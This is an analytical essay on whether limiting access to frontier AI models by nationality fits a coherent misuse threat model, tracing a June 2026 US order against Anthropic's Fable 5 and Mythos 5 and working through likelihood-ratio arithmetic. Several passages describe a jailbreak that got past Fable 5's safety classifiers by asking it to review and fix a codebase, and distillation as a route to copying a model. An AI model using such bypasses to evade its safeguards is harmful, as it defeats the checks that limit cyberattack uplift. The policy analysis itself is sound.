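# Does limiting access to frontier AI models by nationality fit any coherent misuse threat model?

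## What a nationality limit is and what a threat model must say

A nationality limit on an AI model is a rule that grants or refuses access by the user's citizenship or immigration status. It usually applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, some of which can find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Governments and companies restrict such models to keep them from people who would use them to do harm, and nationality is one of several ways to identify those people. The widest limit so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals. Whether such a limit makes sense as protection against misuse depends on who the expected attacker is and how they would use the model.

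### Using a model and holding its weights

Most people use a frontier model without having a copy of it. They type a request into an app, which sends it over the internet to the developer's computers, where the model runs and returns an answer. Companies can also build a model into their own products by having their software send requests through an application programming interface (API). In both cases, the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, stay with the developer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

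A developer that only sells access can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the account. It has no such hold over someone with a copy of the weights, who needs no account and can train the safeguards away. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, there is no account to refuse in the first place. The two cases do touch at one point. In distillation, a group sends a model a massive number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and so gains some of the original's ability without ever touching the weights. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of this, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

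Export law has mostly distinguished between using a technology remotely and receiving the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. Its position was that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). China's October 2026 draft export controls on 23 AI technologies similarly cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In the June order, by contrast, the Commerce Department treated access itself as the export, which Mayer Brown calls novel. The choice matters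 because, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's own foreign employees rather than ordinary users.

### Four limits that look alike

The rules in force classify people in at least four ways, though news reports often describe any restriction on foreign use as a ban on foreigners.

A limit by citizenship applies to a person wherever they are. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order required the company to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including foreign nationals on its own staff.

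A limit by location depends on where the user connects from. OpenAI's list of *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Canada and the United States and omits Russia and China. Under this list, a Russian citizen living in Toronto is in a supported country and a Canadian visiting Moscow is not. OpenAI warns customers about this in a help page titled *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*, which adds that some travellers still get an access error after returning home.

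Corporate ownership is a third basis for limiting access. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic announced that it would refuse service to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. An American who works for the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore cannot use the service at work, while a Chinese citizen who works for a German carmaker can. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a similar approach in a November 2026 US government rule on advanced chips. The rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country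 under a US arms embargo.

Finally, a government can name the organisations it trusts. Two weeks after the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities "and their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Those employees qualified through their employer, whatever their nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

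### Foreign persons and deemed exports

A limit by citizenship is complicated by US export law, which groups some non-citizens with citizens. The law uses the term "foreign person", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as an individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected individual under immigration law. The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations and companies neither incorporated nor registered in the US, and the regulations treat "foreign national" as a synonym. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* counts refugees and people with political asylum as protected individuals. Tourists, students, researchers and diplomats remain foreign persons however long they stay, unless they gain one of the exempt statuses.

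A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Bureau of Industry and Security regulations treat the release as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. In one of the bureau's worked examples, technology released to an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom counts as a transfer to the UK, even if the release happens during a visit to Germany or the United States. Ordinary deemed-export rules can thus treat a Canadian and an Iranian in the same laboratory differently, whereas the June order required a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country.

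Three examples show how far the possible criteria diverge: a Chinese citizen with a green card who lives in Seattle, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa, and an American citizen in Moscow.

| | Only US citizens allowed | "Foreign persons" excluded | Only users in supported countries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card, Seattle | Out | In | In |
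| Canadian engineer on a work visa, San Francisco | Out | Out | In |
| American citizen, Moscow | In | In | Out |

Each of them gets a different set of answers. A limit by ownership or by approved organisation would depend on who employs them, not on any of these facts.

Whether the American in Moscow keeps access depends on the order's exact words. Under Anthropic's summary of the June order, this person does. But the letter itself, as quoted in a Bloomberg News story that News Times republished as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), requires a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Moscow is a destination, so the requirement also covers the American, because of location instead of citizenship. The Canadian may never open an account but still use the model through an employer's coding tool that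 passes requests to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use could also amount to a deemed export.

Other US rules define a US person differently. A Justice Department regulation on sensitive personal data, reproduced on CustomsMobile as *§ 202.256*, counts anyone in the United States as a "U.S. person". Its first example is a citizen of a country of concern, meaning a country the government singles out for stricter controls. A Chinese student in Boston is therefore a US person under this regulation but a foreign person under export controls. Each definition was written for its own statute, and neither measures how dangerous the student is.

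### The parts of a threat model

Security specialists judge that danger using a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do, what access they have and how the harm would come about. An access rule directly changes only the access. The other parts show whether that change would make any difference. Capability matters because the harm attributable to an AI model depends on its uplift, the ability it adds to what someone could do without it. A skilled team that already finds software flaws by hand may mainly gain speed, while a novice may gain the ability to find them at all.

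Anthropic's reasons for its 2025 ownership rule come close to a complete example of a threat model. The actors are companies controlled by authoritarian states, and they get access through subsidiaries in other countries. The intent is the state's more than the staff's, since Anthropic says the law in such countries can compel firms to share data or help intelligence services whatever their employees would prefer. According to Anthropic, the companies could cause harm by building applications that end up serving a hostile military, or by distilling the model to speed up their own AI development. Capability is the weakest part, because the announcement contains no estimate of what these companies could already do with other models. Anthropic also lists competition with American and allied technology firms, of which it is one, among its concerns, and this is a commercial worry as well as a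 security one. Still, a reader can check each part of this argument. That isn't possible with a claim like "foreigners might misuse the model", which covers most of humanity and doesn't specify intent, capability, access or the route to harm.

Three kinds of attacker cover most of the misuse that an access rule might prevent.

A foreign state service is an intelligence or military agency, or a group that works on its orders. It may want secrets, hidden access to another country's power grid, or the model itself. It has trained staff, a budget, and time to wait. If it cannot open an account in its own name, it can try a front company or someone else's identity.

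Non-state attackers range from ransomware gangs and terrorist groups to a single person with a grievance. Their skills and the uplift they could get from a model vary widely. Most would get access as ordinary customers or through a stolen account. They may be citizens of the country that imposes the limit.

An insider, such as an employee or contractor of the developer, already has authorised access to a model, its weights or its safeguards. They could copy the weights, weaken a safeguard or run requests for somebody outside, all without going through the sign-up page. A state intelligence service can recruit an insider, and a protective rule then has to stop the insider regardless of who recruited them.

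### When a limit fits a threat model

A nationality limit fits a threat model if it covers most of the dangerous users, the developer can enforce it, those users have no equal substitute, and it does this with less burden than other available rules.

Coverage is the share of dangerous users to whom the rule applies. Enforcement concerns how many of them the developer then manages to keep out. Some of those it does keep out will move to another model, tool or accomplice, which is known as displacement. These shares multiply:

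share of attackers stopped = share covered × share of those kept out × share of those left with no equal substitute

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule covers 60% of the attackers in question, that the developer keeps out 70% of those, and that half of the people kept out find no equal substitute. The rule then stops only 21% of the attackers. If any one of these shares is close to zero, the rule stops almost none of them, however high the other shares are. A threat model with a single very dangerous actor should weight the shares by expected harm, because one state service may be able to do more damage than a thousand petty fraudsters. Delay also has some value, so a substitute is "equal" only if it serves the attacker's purpose about as well and about as soon.

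Not everyone would accept the condition about substitutes. Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches to control. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government asks whether a model materially expands what an adversary can do beyond what is already available elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, whatever other models can do. Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because nobody can "un-export" a capability that has spread, and proof of novelty may come too late. It is also easier to administer, since officials need not know what every rival model can do.

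The argument from irreversibility is strongest for weights, because no one can recall them once a copy is out. It is weaker for access, which a developer can withdraw within hours, although an attacker keeps whatever they have already learned or distilled. Even a government that fears irreversible spread gains little by closing one of several equivalent sources. The condition therefore still applies to limits on access, but when officials cannot yet tell whether a substitute exists, a short restriction while they find out is easier to defend than an indefinite one.

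The burdens of a nationality limit have to be compared with those of rules that offer similar protection, since a light burden is no advantage if the rule stops nobody. The burden of a nationality limit falls mainly on harmless people who share a legal status with the feared attacker. Rozenshtein notes that a control reaching Anthropic's foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Export law already offers an alternative. Under certain conditions, a company abroad that may lawfully hold US technology can share it with employees of other nationalities, provided it screens them for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security regulation on this point states that nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access".

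## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order of 12 June as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. Officials' initial requests and the terms they finally accepted are the best available evidence of whether they saw foreign nationality itself as the danger.

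### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like work on a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only harmless behaviour.

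A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the upcoming release several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

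Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The two sides also disagreed about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some outlets named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The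 Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

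On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone, including Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

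### The letter and its two legal grounds

According to a copy of the letter quoted by News Times, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license." The company had to apply before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

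The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation would involve. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but no earlier letter had been nearly as broad.

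Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users, or serve military intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

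In the letter as news outlets reported it, only the second ground contains a threat model. The threat is diversion to a foreign military intelligence service, in which someone who obtains the technology lawfully passes it on. Lutnick did not say how such a service would get the models or what it would do with them. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear a factual basis. They add that no one had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

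A rule against diversion might need to reach beyond the countries it is meant to stop, because a Chinese intelligence service that cannot open an account in Beijing could set up a company in Toronto. But it could also set up a company in Delaware or recruit an American, and the order would not have applied to that American's use of the model in the United States. The risk of diversion is a reason to check intermediaries in general, but it doesn't explain why only American ones would be safe.

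Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about this gap six days after the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

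### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about how dangerous that was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's version on X on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He said the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks considered a bypass that made a cyberweapon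 usable serious by definition. He based his account on conversations with people inside and outside government and presented it as what he believed, so parts of it are second-hand.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company called the jailbreak narrow, unlike a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It also said the government had so far provided only verbal evidence.

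Anthropic later disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which its 12 June statement had not mentioned. The company still maintained that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and that the technique got past its classifiers only for requests that are probably harmless and blocked as a precaution.

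Most outside evidence supports Anthropic on the severity of this technique. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. *The Anthropic episode*, an essay by Théodore Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

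The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic cannot call a model uniquely dangerous and also say that a jailbreak of it adds nothing to what the public already has. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak unlocked only a small part of the model's abilities, as Anthropic says it did. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because none of them surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The official was comparing whole models, while Anthropic was comparing the answers that one technique produced. To connect the two comparisons, the government would need to show that the technique, or some extension of it, reached abilities specific to Mythos, and the government has published no evidence of this.

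The dispute over the refusal is harder to settle. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act, while Anthropic's side describes a sudden deadline with no details. The accounts are largely compatible, since neither side claims that the company took the model down voluntarily. A repair was unrealistic within the 90-minute deadline anyway, because the eventual fix required Anthropic to train a new classifier. In practice, the company had to withdraw the models or face an order.

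Semafor reported another motive, which Tom's Hardware also describes. Semafor's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak. Both statements could be true if officials suspected this but chose not to tell Anthropic.

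### Why the order used nationality

Christakis argues that the foreign-person line was "an artifact of the statute", meaning that officials wanted the models offline and used the only law that could do it quickly. He notes that they reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans. When the company refused, officials needed a legal power, and Christakis reviews the ones they could have used.

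The government could use export controls immediately, but they apply to exports and to releases to foreign persons. They offer no obvious way to stop an American in the United States from using an American company's model. The same limit applied in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but Americans could still use it at home.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that came largely from abroad. It also exempts informational materials, and a company selling generated text could have invoked that exemption. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its own orders first and direct supplies, and Christakis considers it a poor fit for recalling a product. No agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration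 can recall a medicine. An executive order that the president had signed on 2 June relied on voluntary testing, which Christakis takes as a further sign that the government did not think it had clear power to shut down a model.

On this reading, restricting access by nationality was not a judgement about who is dangerous. Christakis still criticises the order's effects, because it did not cover an American cybercriminal but cut off a French or British specialist protecting a hospital.

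The sequence of events supports Christakis. Officials asked for a complete withdrawal a few hours before they wrote a rule about foreigners, and they seem to have been content when Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. Sacks said the problem was the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. Christakis' conclusion also holds if the administration acted out of hostility to Anthropic, because a wish to punish an American company would not be a judgement about foreigners either. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, although Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

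The argument explains the order's breadth less well. The law explains why the order did not cover Americans at home, but it did not require Lutnick to treat Canadians like Russians. The military intelligence regulation targets particular countries, and earlier letters had named particular customers. Because Anthropic could not check anyone's nationality, an order limited to Chinese and Russian nationals might well have forced the same shutdown. Officials may have drafted the widest rule they could because they were in a hurry, but none has publicly explained the choice.

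The order's inclusion of Mythos 5 is also hard to justify by a jailbreak of Fable 5, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards to bypass and Anthropic supplied it only to selected partners. The earlier dispute over the Glasswing list and the suspicion of Chinese access would be better reasons, so the concern about foreign states may have been real for Mythos 5 and not just a legal convenience. But that concern was about particular organisations and their connections, and a ban on all foreign nationals is a crude response to it.

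### The case for acting fast

A government that hears that anyone can unlock a powerful hacking tool cannot wait for a perfect assessment. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents an export lawyer's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, explains in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* why leaks matter more than they used to. Some technology always escaped, but this made little difference when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it. With China close behind in AI, a leak can now make a lot of difference. Christakis, despite his criticism, thinks European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible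 warning of this kind.

The reasoning can be put as a simple comparison. A pause is worthwhile if

chance that the jailbreak is serious × harm the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

If officials saw a 5% chance that the jailbreak was serious, and a serious one would cause $20 billion of damage before Anthropic could fix it (both numbers are invented), the expected damage would be $1 billion. A pause that prevented all of that damage would be reasonable if it cost less than $1 billion, even though the alarm would be false 19 times out of 20.

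This is a good argument for a pause, but not for a nationality limit. If the jailbreak was serious, it was also serious when Americans used it. The order worked as an emergency stop only because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. If it could have, the same order would have left Fable 5 running for every US citizen in the country, including any criminals among them, and would have prevented less harm.

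The comparison also changes as evidence comes in. By the middle of the following week, technical staff from both sides had met repeatedly and outside specialists had disputed the danger. If the chance of a serious jailbreak falls from 5% to 0.5%, the expected damage in the example falls to $100 million, while the losses from the pause keep growing. Those losses include protection, since Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems. A precautionary order therefore needs a review date and a test for ending it. Lutnick's letter had neither. It included instructions for Anthropic to apply for a licence, and the order otherwise remained in force "until further notice".

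Reinsch's argument for caution is that no patch is permanent, so it is a conceit to believe that technology companies can always fix such problems. Anthropic itself says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. But if the possibility of another jailbreak were enough to keep a model offline, no developer could sell a frontier model to anyone, American or foreign. Caution can justify a pause of a few days while specialists examine a report. The justification weakens with each week after that unless they find something.

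### How the controls ended

The order was first relaxed on 26 June, two weeks after it was issued (Mayer Brown incorrectly says one week). According to Reddie (2026), Lutnick wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Axios reported that the exemption covered the approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

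Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. An Indian engineer at an approved power company could use it while an American accountant still could not use Fable 5. Readmitting foreign employees to the more powerful model makes sense if officials trusted employers to control how their staff used it, but would be odd if officials thought that foreign nationality made a user dangerous.

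On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a company that sued over the order, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research, and began working with other companies to draft a shared scale for jailbreak severity. On 1 July, Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

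The technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more ordinary coding work. According to the company, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement of the old safeguards fits poorly with the government's original position, though the public account of it comes from Anthropic.

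None of the published conditions requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The exact terms of its commitments are still undisclosed, but Fable 5 returned to users around the world, so any private terms did not include a general ban on foreigners. Anthropic's older restrictions on China and other unsupported places were separate from the order.

The order's ending may have been a political compromise, which would make it poor evidence of what officials had feared. The administration was under pressure from industry, Congress and allied governments, and may have accepted a remedy it considered incomplete. The new classifier does little about the threat named in the June letter, because a front company for a foreign intelligence service could still open an account and use Fable 5 for anything the safeguards allow. Either the jailbreak was the main concern all along, as Sacks said, or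 the government decided it could accept the remaining risk of diversion. In both cases, after 18 days of a rule based on nationality, it chose to manage the risk through safeguards and cooperation.

### Whether remote use is an export

The order's legal basis remained in doubt throughout. Critics of the order argue mainly that the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, while remote users receive only answers. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release.

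The government could reply that access amounts to release because users can distil the model from its answers. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to software, which people write as readable source code and computers run as object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chat service one.

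Rozenshtein suggests another legal theory for the government and calls its basis at least plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. This theory avoids the argument about release, since the user receives the answer, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Rozenshtein writes, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them. The legal question would then depend on the same facts as the dispute over the jailbreak.

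In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

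Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Among other claims, Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The controls ended a week later, and Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether remote use of a model is an export.

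In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define either condition. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its stock market listing prospectus that similar government actions could occur in future, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

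## How much nationality says about whether a user is dangerous

Christakis, who traced the June order's wording to the statute, also calls nationality "a poor proxy for dangerous use". A nationality limit resembles a medical screening test, since it divides users into two groups and treats everyone within a group alike. It can miss dangerous people or block harmless ones, and simple arithmetic shows how often each happens under different assumptions about the attackers.

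### Coverage, false blocks and the likelihood ratio

Two rates describe the test. For a rule against all foreign users, statisticians write coverage as P(foreign | dangerous), the probability that a user is foreign given that they are dangerous. The false-block rate, P(foreign | harmless), is the share of harmless users to whom the same rule applies. Dividing coverage by the false-block rate gives the likelihood ratio:

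likelihood ratio = P(foreign | dangerous) / P(foreign | harmless)

If the ratio is 1, foreigners are equally common among harmless and dangerous users, so nationality is no evidence of whether a user is dangerous. As the ratio rises above 1, being foreign becomes stronger evidence that a user is dangerous.

Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a conclusion about an individual. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the number of dangerous users with the number of harmless ones:

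odds that a foreign user is dangerous = odds that any user is dangerous × likelihood ratio

The case for refusing a particular foreigner depends on P(dangerous | foreign), the probability that a foreign user is dangerous. This can be tiny even if every attacker is foreign. An official who says that most attackers are foreign is talking about P(foreign | dangerous). The formula helps avoid the common mistake of confusing the two.

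### A limit on all foreign users

Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 90% are foreign and 1,000 are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but 90% is realistic for a popular American service. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users lived outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. The United States accounts for 21.6% of Claude use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. Both figures measure location, not citizenship, so they are only a rough guide.

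The assumption most favourable to the limit is that all 1,000 dangerous users are foreign. Coverage is then 100% and the false-block rate is just under 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Even then, learning that a user is foreign raises the chance that they are dangerous only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 90,000. Nationality therefore provides almost no information about whether an individual user is dangerous.

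Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so this ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-block rate, however good the intelligence about attackers is. When dangerous users are rare, the false-block rate is almost equal to the share of all users who are foreign. Even if only 78% of users were foreign, as the Claude figure might suggest, the ratio could not exceed about 1.28.

The ratio can also fall below 1. If half the dangerous users were American, it would be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A foreign user would then have a 1 in 180,000 chance of being dangerous and an American a 1 in 20,000 chance. With this user base, the average American would be nine times as risky as the average foreigner, even though news that foreigners had carried out half of all attacks might sound like a reason for a nationality limit.

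The test is more informative about Americans. If every dangerous user is foreign, US citizenship rules a user out. But if 95% of dangerous users are foreign, an American has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being dangerous and a foreigner has about a 1 in 95,000 chance, roughly twice as high. At 90%, the two chances are equal. The case for limiting all foreigners therefore depends more on showing that almost no attackers are American than on showing that many are foreign.

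### A limit on countries of concern

A narrower group can give a much stronger signal. If citizens of countries of concern make up 2% of users in the same invented population but half of the dangerous ones, coverage is 50%, the false-block rate is about 2%, and the likelihood ratio is about 25. Each of these users has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 100,000 for users overall.

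| | Block all foreign users | Block countries of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users covered | 1,000 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Harmless users blocked | 89,999,000 | 1,999,500 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1.11 | about 25 |
| Harmless users blocked per dangerous one | about 90,000 | about 4,000 |

The narrower rule is far more selective, yet it still blocks about 4,000 harmless people for each dangerous one because dangerous users are so rare. If there were 10,000 of them instead of 1,000, and the rule blocked the same share of them, the likelihood ratio would stay at 25 but the rule would block only about 400 harmless people per dangerous one. Bruce Schneier argues on his blog, Schneier on Security, that most people who fit a profile are innocent because real attackers are so rare. He accepts that profiling is more likely to work if the attackers all belong to one ethnic group. According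 to HuffPost, a German data search covered 8.3 million people between 2001 and 2003, looking for traits that included religion and national origin, and found no terrorists.

A government also gains little by extending a limit from countries of concern to all foreigners. In the table, the extension blocks another 88 million people, of whom 500 are dangerous, or about 176,000 harmless people for each dangerous one.

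The case for the narrower rule is stronger because attackers differ in the damage they do. If half of dangerous users come from countries of concern, and each of them would do ten times as much damage as each of the others, a rule that covers only that half covers 91% of the expected damage. This could be true when the main fear is a hostile intelligence service.

The other is that nationality can add to other evidence. Suppose a user makes a series of requests that is 400 times as common among dangerous users as among harmless ones. On its own, this raises the odds that the user is dangerous to about 1 to 250. If the user is also from a country of concern, and the two signs are independent, the odds rise to about 1 to 10, which could justify human review. Knowing only that the user is foreign would move the odds from 1 to 250 to 1 to 225, which is too small a change to justify checking a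 passport.

A high likelihood ratio does not guarantee good coverage, however. *Citizenship Likely an Unreliable Indicator of Terrorist Threat to the United States*, a leaked 2017 draft from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), studied 82 mostly US-based people involved in terrorism inspired by foreign groups. Slightly more than half were native-born Americans. The rest came from 26 countries, led by Pakistan with five people, so a rule against people from Pakistan would have covered only about 6% of the 82. A department spokesperson called the draft "an incomplete product", according to BuzzFeed News' *Homeland Security Intelligence Report Disputes Premise Of Trump's Travel Ban*. In *Leaked DHS Report Contradicts White House Claims on Travel Ban* (2017), Nora Ellingsen, formerly of the FBI's counterterrorism division, went further and argued that country of origin has no significant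 correlation with attacks. The draft's counts of attackers cannot establish that, because they do not account for each country's share of the population. If a country had 6% of the attackers and 0.1% of the population, its likelihood ratio would be about 60, but a rule against its citizens would still miss 94% of the attackers.

### The case for blocking every foreign user anyway

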